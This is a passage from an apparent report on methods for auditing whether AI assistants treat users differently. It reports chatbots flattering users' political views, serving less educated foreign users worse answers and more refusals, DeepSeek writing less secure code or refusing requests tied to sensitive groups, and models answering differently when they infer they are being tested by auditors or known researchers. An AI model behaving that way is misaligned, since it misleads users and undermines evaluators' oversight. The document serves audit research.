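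On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user. Grok, xAI's assistant, sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Gemma, which is Google's family of downloadable models and not its Gemini assistant, refused to take a position for anyone. Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but did not move toward their views. Timoneda counted refusals as results. An auditor who discarded them as missing data would not have seen that Claude refused some groups more often than others.

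The experiment also included a question with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and every system agreed with the user. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same position. Since these five had adjusted their answers about pizza, they probably detected the simulated users' cues on the serious topics too, but did not adjust their answers to match.

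In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to improvise the user's side of conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The model played five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a cranky, a curious and a sympathetic version. The researchers ran each of the 15 versions 100 times. The characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology, and stopped when they judged that the chatbot had come to agree with them or never would.

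*AI Pandering* (2026) reports that the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This is evidence of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbots treat users differently when the request is the same, because the characters made different arguments. Better evidence of that comes from six questions the researchers asked in identical words at the end of every conversation. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" in about 60–70% of replies to the most conservative character, compared with over 85% for the centrist and liberal ones. Grok's rate was about 75% for the liberal characters and 65% for the most conservative one.

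Most of the replies without a flat "no" were still accurate. In them, ChatGPT acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence, so conservatives got a softer correction more often than a false answer. ChatGPT answered "no" to practically everyone when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, and its explanation of global warming's causes did not vary with the user's politics. Differences were more widespread when ChatGPT was asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

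A model playing the user may give in to the chatbot, which would make it look as though the chatbot had agreed. To check for this, Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-4o read the transcripts. In most combinations of character, tone and topic, the simulated user held its position in more than 85% of conversations. The curious centrist abandoned its view most often, in 11% of conversations about elections. The cranky characters almost never changed their position, yet they drew the most agreement from the chatbots, the opposite of what one would expect if the simulated users were giving in.

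In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority also tested several chatbots by giving them descriptions of voters' positions and asking which party to vote for. This measured the accuracy of the voting advice rather than an audience effect, because the positions were part of the request and the advice should change with them. To measure an audience effect, the regulator would have to keep the positions the same and change something irrelevant, such as the voter's name or dialect.

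### Education, language and affiliation

Political personas mostly reveal differences in tone and opinion, but other cues have changed how often a model answers correctly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed a short first-person biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. About half tested common misconceptions, and the rest were science exam questions. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all from 2024, so the results don't describe current products.

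To isolate the effect of education, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. Claude's scores on the science questions were as follows.

| Biography before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 95.6% |
| More educated, US | 94.1% |
| More educated, Iran | 94.8% |
| Less educated, US | 91.7% |
| Less educated, Iran | 69.3% |

Claude's score fell 26 points when the user was both less educated and foreign, but it fell little with either trait alone. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the same test. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given, and some of those refusals imitated broken English. An audit that varied one trait at a time would have missed most of these differences.

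The 69.3% score depends partly on the particular biography. In another part of the study, Claude's score fell only to about 80% with different biographies of less educated Iranians, one male and one female. Scores can therefore differ by about ten points between personas with the same stated traits, which suggests that an auditor should write several biographies for each combination of traits and treat the variation between them as another source of noise.

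The cue can also be an affiliation. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tests whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for organizations that the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. CrowdStrike sent the model 50 programming tasks, five times each under each of 121 versions of the system prompt. One version asked for code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and others mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the prompt had no such phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

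The 8.2-point gap is weak evidence on its own. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, and a simple comparison of two such batches gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 120 phrases, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold even if none had any effect. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found significant increases for several politically sensitive phrases. The model judge that scored the programs agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether code was vulnerable, but the human checked only 85 programs. That is fewer than one per version of the prompt, too few to establish whether the judge was equally accurate for all versions.

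CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line taught it negative associations with certain names, which affect the code it writes. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. A more mundane explanation is that unusual settings lower code quality in general. Testing this would require prompts that mention equally obscure but politically neutral places, and CrowdStrike's list included none. Its only geographical or political phrases without a direct link to China were the USA and the Islamic State.

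The refusals are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive and a plan for the whole program, followed by a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

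### Personas as caricatures

Real people rarely introduce themselves the way simulated users do. Poole-Dayan and colleagues generated some of their user biographies by asking GPT-4 for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English". Bisbee and colleagues concede that their characters argue more coherently and consistently than most people who discuss politics with a chatbot. Real users are also harder to interpret. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which users reported that models understood their political views accurately about half the time.

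Bisbee and colleagues reply that the error should make the measured effect a ceiling on what real users experience, because if a chatbot must infer someone's politics before it can pander to them, an unusually clear character makes that easier. This seems right for a single conversation with a stranger. It is less convincing for an assistant with memory, which may have years of evidence about a user whose individual messages reveal very little. The experience with Google accounts, where invented histories had no effect and real accounts did, also suggests that simulated users can understate the effect.

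More realistic materials partly solve this problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also adapted the biographies of real PhD students from university websites, changing the names, countries and institutions. Claude got 95.6% of the science questions right with no biography, 92.9% with the Iranian man's version and 91.3% with the Iranian woman's. The generated biography of a well-educated Iranian had lowered its score by less than a point. The more natural text had the larger effect here, so an artificial persona can understate a difference as well as exaggerate it. Auditors can use a caricature as an easy way to find out where to look, but they shouldn't treat its numbers as estimates of what happens to real users. Research comparing simulated users with real ones supports the same caution.

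### The tester is also an audience

When a test question has no persona attached, the model may still guess who would ask it and adapt its answer to that person. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, examined this with six models and 30,990 responses to standard political questionnaires. With no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. Adding "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered that share to 14–43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

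On the researchers' main scale, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left. They used a permutation test on the six models to check whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If the imbalance were random, each model would be equally likely to move further right or further left, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations. All six moved further right. Only that combination and its opposite, all six moving further left, are so one-sided, so the p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%, the lowest possible with six models. The test treats the models as independent, although they were probably trained on much of the same text.

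According to Törnberg and Schimmel, a progressive persona changes so little because the models already assume that the questioner leans left. When asked to describe the person behind an ordinary test question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses, often because the question was multiple-choice. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive persona and 19% for a conservative one.

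The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. The researchers acknowledge that a model's report about what a questioner wants may not reflect what produced its answer. Scores that start on the left also have less room to move further left. Telling the models that an academic was auditing them barely changed the scores. This could be because they were already answering as if an academic were auditing them, or because that information doesn't affect their answers.

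The comparison between two personas mostly holds up against this objection, because both face the same test-like question and the difference between their answers still comes from the cue. The objection is more serious for the condition without a cue. An auditor can't treat that answer as a neutral baseline, and a single score for a model's political bias only measures how it answers one kind of questioner. Revealing the persona through small talk and then asking the question in ordinary conversation, as Timoneda does, should make the exchange look less like a test.

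Some models also respond differently depending on the tester's name. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's email address in the text the model reads. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this feature in 2026 to present Claude with 280 users in four groups of 70: well-known AI researchers, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a request that might or might not be harmful.

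The 70 ordinary people served as a control, like Hannak's duplicate account. The small variation in their results showed how much the score could differ between identities by chance. Compared with them, well-known AI researchers made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident, on average, that it would act as it had said. That effect is small, but some individuals had much larger ones. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary average. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to be suspicious of borderline requests from her, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of those from Emily Bender, a linguist.

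In a smaller comparison across 24 models from several companies, Askell's name lowered 22 models' confidence in their own behaviour, and the drop was significant for 16 after correction for the number of tests. The effect isn't specific to Askell. When the researchers repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked 45th and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ranked first.

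These are the people most likely to be testing a model. The newest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 3% of the reasoning traces examined, so an auditor who works from a recognizable account could get unrepresentative answers with no sign of it in the transcript. Using an unremarkable account avoids this problem, but the audit would then miss any special treatment of real, recognizable people, because invented names cannot trigger it.

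### Where simulated users run out

The auditor decides which simulated user gets which cue, so if the controls hold, a difference beyond the noise must come from the cue. No observational study of real users can isolate the cue's effect as directly. The method also exposes no private conversations, so the auditor can publish everything. Bisbee and colleagues put all their conversation logs online, and anyone who doubts their scoring can redo it. Audits of online advertising get the same advantages from paired adverts.

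Outsiders who audit an assistant with simulated users don't know what its real users ask. Timoneda can establish that Grok answers conservatives and liberals differently about abortion, but not how many people ask Grok about abortion or how many of them reveal their politics first. A simulated audit therefore measures the effect only for the questions the auditor chose, and the total harm could be anything from negligible to very large.

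The number of conversations needed also grows quickly as auditors add cues. Ten cues with two values each make 1,024 combinations. At 440 answers per combination, as in the earlier refusal example, testing a single question would take about 450,000 conversations. Auditors therefore have to guess which combinations matter, and few would have guessed that a biography describing a user from Iran with little schooling would lower a model's science score by 26 points.

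Running many accounts may also break a provider's terms of service and trigger its bot defences. Hannak and colleagues gave each of their accounts its own name and photograph and read the welcome emails, so that Google would not detect them. To their knowledge, Google never blocked one. A provider that recognized test accounts could also treat them better than its customers' accounts.

Memory is the hardest part of a simulated user to fake. An auditor can write a false biography in a minute, but not years of inconsistent conversations about work, health and family. Scripts could generate similar conversations, at some expense, but the auditor couldn't tell whether they resembled any real person's. Real people's accounts do contain such histories, and some of those people are willing to help.

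## Volunteers and donated conversation histories

Volunteers can help an audit by asking the assistant the auditor's questions from their own accounts, or by donating past conversations. If everyone asks the same question, the auditor can compare the answers directly. Donated conversations contain the requests people really make, but these vary between donors, so differences in the assistant's answers can reflect what each donor asked as well as how the assistant treated them.

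### Set questions on real accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, compared real accounts with the bare model. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. These appear to be the same 800 people who received the haircut and credit card suggestions that Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared by race and gender.

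The volunteers pasted each of the 13 survey questions into a new chat. Nine asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or companies the user might like. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a test of simple moral judgements. The researchers also ran what they call an offline evaluation, sending the questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API with no information about any user.

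When the question was about companies, offline answers included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% on the volunteers' accounts. The accounts produced more varied recommendations than the API on all nine questions by all three measures: the number of distinct options, how often the five most popular options came up, and how evenly the answers were spread.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo tested whether three kinds of simulated user, all run through the API, could reproduce this variety. For the first kind, the model initially read a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats from a service whose users knew that it would share them. For the second, it read a WildChat conversation on a subject close to the question. For the third, it was given a written profile of the user. The simulated users based on conversations got less varied recommendations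 than the real accounts. Those based on profiles tended to get the most varied recommendations, often more varied than those the real accounts got.

The researchers see promise in profiles if auditors can match them to the real population, which is a demanding condition. Their own profiles each combined a random description with five random statements, so the same user could be a mayor working on village health services and a retired grandparent of eight. Such a population might produce as many different company names as real users do and still poorly reflect which users see which companies. Other auditors can at least calibrate their simulated users against the published answers from the 800 volunteers.

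The study doesn't show that personalization caused the whole fall from 93% to 35%. The chat page and the API can give different answers even with memory off, and each volunteer collected only one answer per question, so the study can't separate tailoring from chance. A better control, modeled on Robertson's incognito window, would have volunteers ask every question several times with memory and custom instructions on, and several times with them off. This would keep each volunteer's subscription, location and product version the same.

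Answers to the medical questions suggest that accuracy may vary too. On one question, the real accounts received all four possible answers, and among the simulated users only the profiles came close to that spread. However, the researchers had deliberately picked questions on which the models' answers already varied. For a broader test, they used 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users of each kind they tested. The variation in scores was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, and Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any offline run. Because of the cost, the researchers did not run this longer test on real accounts.

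Volunteers are also hard to keep. According to the longer version of the paper, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, 1,606 people started the survey and 800 finished it. Some were reluctant to log in, and others found the chatbot too slow. The researchers had already cut the survey to 13 questions because people in the pilot gave up on longer ones. The researchers also checked a sample of 50 links to the original chats, and 32 were usable. Of those, 27 matched what the volunteer had submitted, four included earlier conversation despite instructions to start a new chat, and one had the wrong content.

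The survey changed the settings on some accounts, because it told ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions. Anyone who normally kept memory off was therefore not testing the assistant as they usually used it.

### Google results from volunteers' browsers

Software can submit the queries instead. Before the German federal election of September 2017, AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates automated systems, and researchers in Kaiserslautern offered the public a browser plug-in. Every four hours, it searched Google for the names of 16 parties and politicians and sent back the results. More than 4,000 people took part, according to a press release carried by idw, a German science news service. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) analysed over 8 million records from more than 1,500 of the volunteers, covering the five weeks before the vote.

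Krafft, Gamer and colleagues analysed the first month of data in *Filterblase geplatzt?* and found that searches for prominent politicians returned about nine ordinary results, of which any two users shared seven or eight on average. Being logged in did not make the results more individual. AlgorithmWatch (2018) found that in searches for politicians, logged-in users shared 0.85 more results with one another than logged-out users did. A later paper from the project, *What did you see?*, concludes that the room for personalization was so small that any filter bubble in this data was negligible.

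The project had no matched control, so it could only put an upper limit on the effect of personalization. Two volunteers might see different lists because of their interests, their location, or a change in Google's index. Together, these causes accounted for one or two results in nine, so personalization can't have accounted for more. A large total difference would have established very little about personalization. This reasoning is much less useful for an assistant, because its answers differ a good deal by chance.

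The finding also applies only to those searches at that time. In *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022) gave simulated users realistic browsing histories and found that Google's results did differ substantially between them. Google favoured local news and websites the user had visited before, but did not generally favour sites that shared the user's ideology.

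A plug-in could ask ChatGPT questions in the same way, but 16 questions every four hours would soon fill the volunteer's chat history with topics that interest the auditor, and ChatGPT's memory feature might save them. The plug-in would have to ask questions rarely, or delete each chat and any memory created from it.

### Requesting and donating a history

Past conversations avoid this problem because they took place before the audit began. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and then give it to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used this right to build InVivoGPT, a collection of ChatGPT histories from 300 people.

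The researchers used Prolific to select people who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity on ChatGPT. They explained the risks and obtained consent. Each participant then followed written instructions to request their data from OpenAI and uploaded it to a donation website that the researchers had built. Participants had to donate their conversations, and could add files, chats they had shared with others and their ratings of replies. The researchers did not collect the file containing the user's name, email address and phone number. Participants then answered a survey about themselves. Someone who gave everything earned $12, of which $5 was for the conversations. The researchers keep the data on secure servers and will delete it within three years of the project's end.

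About half of the donors lived in the US, where the GDPR generally doesn't give people this right. They presumably relied on OpenAI offering everyone the same export.

The collection holds 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Karnam and colleagues compared it with 300 of the heaviest users in WildChat. Their donors had been active for an average of 714 days, compared with 333 for the WildChat users, and their conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6. WildChat's users also knew from the start that others would read what they wrote. These differences may partly explain why simulated users with WildChat histories showed less variety than real accounts, since a single WildChat conversation is a poor substitute for two years of use. Dash and colleagues counted memories in histories from InVivoGPT.

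Two larger collections followed in 2026. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, describe 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The donors exported their histories in February 2026, and software replaced names, places and phone numbers with general labels as soon as each file arrived. (Here, too, over 95% of memories arose without an explicit request, even though the search for such requests included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases.)

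*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the InVivoGPT method to four assistants. It covers 171,264 conversations from 613 users: 310 of ChatGPT, 102 of Claude, 101 of DeepSeek and 100 of Grok. Each company exports its data in a different format, and DeepSeek's files can lack details such as the web queries the assistant sent. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies design these files to satisfy access requests rather than to support research, and can change them at any time.

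The legal basis may also change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would let companies refuse, delay or charge for some access requests. One possible ground, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, is that a request is not exclusively about data protection, which could well describe a request made to donate data to an audit. The EU's data protection authorities want any such refusal to depend on abusive intent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The final wording was still undecided in October 2026, when the member states agreed on their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

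### How many donors an audit needs

Suppose an assistant refuses 2.0% of one group's requests and 2.2% of another's. Over 100 million requests, that difference amounts to 200,000 extra refusals. To detect it, an auditor who takes one request from each person needs the following number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the two rates filled in, this becomes

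n = 7.84 × (0.019600 + 0.021516) / 0.002² ≈ 80,600

No donation project has had close to that many participants. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap.

A collection the size of InVivoGPT, split evenly, would have 150 people in each group. If one group's refusal rate is 2.0% (3 people), the other's must be about 9.5% (14 people) for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap of 4.5 points would reach significance only about half the time, and smaller gaps would usually go undetected. InVivoGPT itself has 183 men and 109 women, so a comparison by gender would be even less likely to detect a given gap.

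Each donor gives hundreds of conversations, but these are less informative than the same number from different people, because one person's conversations resemble one another. Someone who often asks about drug doses will get many refusals, and someone who asks only about spreadsheets will get almost none. InVivoGPT averages 461 conversations per person, so 150 people would supply about 69,000. To account for the similarity, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between two conversations from the same person. If ρ were 0.05, an illustrative value, the divisor would be 24, and the 69,000 conversations would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. The smallest gap the auditor could reliably detect would then be about 1.2 points. Collecting more conversations from the same people would hardly reduce it,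 because they could never be equivalent to more than 150/0.05, or 3,000, independent conversations.

Donated histories can therefore reveal large group gaps and will miss small ones.

### Who donates

Donors choose to take part, so they may differ from other users in ways that affect the result. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only a third of those, roughly a quarter of the whole group, managed to do so. People who trusted researchers were more likely to be willing and to finish. People with the most sensitive conversations are probably also the most reluctant to donate them, and an assistant's treatment of users may matter most in those conversations.

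Weighting can correct part of this. If a third of donors but half of all users are women, the auditor can count each woman's data more heavily. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as trust, or supply data for people missing from the sample. Only one of the 1,057 donors Zaman and Hoque kept for analysis was 65 or older, and Karnam and colleagues excluded light users by design.

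Self-selection among donors undermines estimates of how often the assistant refuses requests from women in general. It is much less of a problem for a test that sends the same donor's question to the assistant under two different names, because both answers respond to the same request. An effect found this way is real for those donors, but it may be larger or smaller in the rest of the population.

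### People who never agreed

Donated histories also contain information about people who haven't consented to the donation, such as a sister whose divorce comes up in a chat. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges. This figure is approximate because they used GPT-4o to label personal data, and it was right in 79% of a sample that people checked. Zhao and colleagues argue that a person's right to obtain their own data doesn't release researchers from the duty to limit the exposure of others.

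The usual response is to remove names and other identifiers, which helps but does not make a history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using histories from 1,057 donors in the same four countries. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to flag messages that stated the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and discarded those messages. They then asked the same model to guess the writer's traits from the remaining messages. They report its accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of each group's members it found. A score of 1 means it made no errors.

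| Trait | F1 when always guessing the commonest group | F1 of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The first 5% of a person's history was typically enough for a stable, correct guess of their country or gender. Country is easy to guess, since someone who writes in Portuguese is probably the Brazilian. Knowing that a writer is a man in Nigeria also doesn't identify him. But histories contain much more specific clues, and many remain after explicit statements are removed.

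Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by controlling who reads the donated conversations. Amani and colleagues don't release them, and when they used models as judges, they sent each company's conversations only to that company's own models. Zaman and Hoque ran a downloadable model offline. With either approach, donors must still trust the research team, and the people they mention, such as a donor's sister, still haven't been asked for consent.

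### Extracting features on the donor's device

Another approach keeps the text on the donor's own computer. The donor downloads their history and opens the researchers' program in a browser. The program reads the file locally and sends back only the features the study needs. Zhao and colleagues describe several tools of this kind. Port lets researchers specify what to extract from each type of file. The Data Donation Module filters data in the browser and links it to a questionnaire. Dona, built for messaging apps such as WhatsApp, sends the times and lengths of messages under anonymous identifiers, but never their text.

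For an audit of assistants, the program might produce one row per conversation, listing the month, the topic, whether the assistant refused, and the length of its reply (for example, March, medical, refused, 60 words). Private details, such as the sister's divorce, would stay on the volunteer's computer. An auditor could use these rows to calculate refusal rates by topic and group, and so estimate how much of the gap between groups arises because they ask about different topics.

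The drawback is that the auditor must decide in advance what to measure and can't go back to the text. Zhao and colleagues note that an auditor can't tell support from hostility by message lengths and times. A small language model on the donor's device could score tone or hedging, but its errors would be hard to find. If it mistook polite refusals for answers more often in Indian English than in American English, the audit would report a difference between the groups that came from the scoring model. Auditors could check for this by asking a few donors in each group to share full conversations and scoring those by hand.

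Even the rows reveal something about the donor. For example, 40 medical questions in a month suggest an illness. A later section explains how cryptography can combine the donors' figures so that researchers see only the totals.

### Replaying donated prompts

A donated conversation shows what the assistant told one person, but not what it would have told somebody else. If a woman received a cautious answer about her investments, auditors can't tell from her history whether a man who asked the same question in the same words would have received the same answer.

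The auditor can supply the missing comparison by replaying a volunteer's prompt with only the audience cue changed. This tests real requests instead of questions the auditor invented. The auditor can also repeat each prompt as often as the budget allows, so detecting a small effect no longer takes 80,600 people. Kearney and colleagues did something similar when they added set questions to real conversations.

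Amani and colleagues replayed donated prompts to compare models rather than users. They drew 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT histories, half from conversations where ChatGPT had searched the web and half from ones where it hadn't. An automated filter rejected any conversation with identifying information, and several of the researchers read all the remaining prompts before the team sent them to four companies' APIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of the prompts, Grok-4.3 for 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584 and GPT-5.3-chat for 140.

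ChatGPT had searched when answering 500 of these prompts, so the replay did not reproduce what the donors had experienced. Many of the original answers came from older models, and the chat page has its own instructions about when to search. To see how much the instructions mattered, the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat. Its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made with the same instructions. The model therefore mattered more than the instructions, and a replay with the wrong model can badly misrepresent the assistant that people used.

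Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of conversations, so a strict privacy filter could also discard about a third of the material, including much of what people ask about their health and families. Opening messages lack the earlier exchanges that might have shown the assistant who was asking, so the prompts that are safest to replay reveal the least about the user.

The remaining text may still suggest who wrote it. In Zaman and Garimella's test, Llama relied heavily on stereotypes when inferring gender, such as that people who ask technical questions are men, and it misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men. If an assistant makes similar inferences, changing the name from Anthony to Ashley on a question about Linux may have little effect, because the subject already suggests a man. The replay would correctly measure the effect of the name but miss the effects of all other gender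 cues.

A more faithful replay would send each message to the version of the assistant that first answered it, with the same instructions and memories, and change only one cue. Outside researchers can't do this with an exported file, but the provider can come much closer.

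## Providers replaying real conversations and reporting the results

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* is still the fullest public account of a provider replaying real conversations. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written between late 2023 and January 2024, put different names in the assistant's memory or custom instructions, and generated new answers.

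To compare women with men, the researchers used the 15 most common names of each gender in US birth records since 1960. To compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users, they used 40 names for each combination of race and gender. For every prompt, they drew two names at random from each group, which gave four pairs of answers per comparison.

GPT-4o was the model judge. Software had already removed personal details from the prompts, and the researchers developed the judge's instructions on public chats before running it on private ones. They published only percentages and short phrases such as "debug code", after checking that each phrase was too general to compromise a user's privacy. Unlike differential privacy, this procedure sets no mathematical limit on what the published figures leak, but a percentage over thousands of chats probably reveals very little about any one of them.

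Real prompts are useful because they differ from those in many earlier fairness tests, which asked models to make decisions about other people, such as whether to approve a loan. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 such test prompts with 18,900 real chats, and clustering software that had no information about their origin separated the two sets almost perfectly (99.7%). A model's decisions on loan applications may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats someone who wants help with a CV.

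### Quality, stereotypes and unexpected differences

The judge scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and politeness. The researchers then compared the average scores and refusal rates for each group.

To check for harmful stereotypes, the judge read two answers side by side. In one example, the user typed "RRSO is what". When the user was named Robert, ChatGPT listed several guesses, starting with a radiation safety officer. When the user was named Stephanie, it explained an operation to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes. Both the judge and a panel of people rated this pair as a harmful stereotype, although Stephanie probably got the more useful answer.

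When the researchers showed the judge which answer had gone to which group, it classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the groups and asked the judge which answer a woman or a man would stereotypically receive. They also replaced the user's name in the answers with a placeholder. Because the judge tended to favour an answer for its position, the researchers had it rate every pair in both orders and kept the lower of the two probabilities.

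As in the "ECE" example, the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of forward ones, which gives a net rate. Suppose people ask for a story about somebody at work, and the assistant makes the main character a nurse in 12% of stories for women and 10% of stories for men. If the auditor draws one story for each, the chances are

Forward (only the woman's story has a nurse): 0.12 × 0.90 = 10.8%

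Reverse (only the man's story has a nurse): 0.10 × 0.88 = 8.8%

Net rate: 10.8% − 8.8% = 2.0%

An auditor who counted only forward pairs would report more than five times the true effect. The net rate equals the gap between 12% and 10%, and this holds for any two probabilities p and q, because p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

The subtraction also removes some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge raises false alarms at random, they raise both rates equally and cancel. But if it misses half of the real cases, the forward rate falls to 5.4%, the reverse rate to 4.4% and the net rate to 1.0%, half the true figure. A low net rate can therefore mean either that the assistant is fair or that the judge misses many real cases.

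The third measure is a search for differences that nobody thought of in advance. The judge reads seven prompts at a time, each with answers from a "Model A" and a "Model B", and lists the differences that recur. The researchers don't tell it that both are the same model answering women and men. After merging duplicates, the judge goes through all the pairs with a question such as "Which response uses simpler language?". The researchers keep a feature only if the groups differ significantly on it after a statistical correction for the number of features tested. Each description can have at most six words, which leaves little room for private details.

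### What the replay found

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for each of the six models. The rate varied widely by task and was highest for open-ended writing. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate above 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks the researchers defined.

Reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as forward ones in GPT-4o mini's answers, so the name did affect them, though rarely.

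Racial stereotypes generally received lower ratings than gender stereotypes. Travel was the exception, mainly because ChatGPT tended slightly to match restaurants to the user's apparent ethnicity. It suggested an Asian fusion restaurant in San Francisco to Quynh and an American one to Carole. The researchers found no significant difference in quality by gender or race. In 100,000 chats with GPT-4o mini, the largest gap on any of the nine criteria was 0.15%.

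Eloundou and colleagues searched for other differences and found many small ones. Answers to women used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, and stories for women more often had a heroine (52.7%). The researchers treat these results as a proof of concept because people often disagreed with the judge about such features.

The researchers also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, the late training stage that rewards a model for answers people prefer. The finished models produced stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less often. For this comparison, the researchers picked tasks that had shown bias, so the improvement on other tasks may have been different.

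Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rate was about twice as high when ChatGPT stored the user's name in memory as when it stored the name in custom instructions. This may be because custom instructions came with a warning to the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. If so, the provider could reduce some differential treatment by rewriting a few sentences in the prompt, without retraining the model.

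The study's lasting value is in its method. The models it covered (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini) are now outdated, and ChatGPT's memory has since become far more extensive.

### Can the judge be trusted?

To check whether the judge agreed with people, Eloundou and colleagues recruited 454 workers from 48 mostly English-speaking countries. For each kind of comparison, the workers rated about 50 pairs of answers to public prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the workers' average, and 0 would mean no relationship.

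| What the judge rated | Correlation with people | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% |

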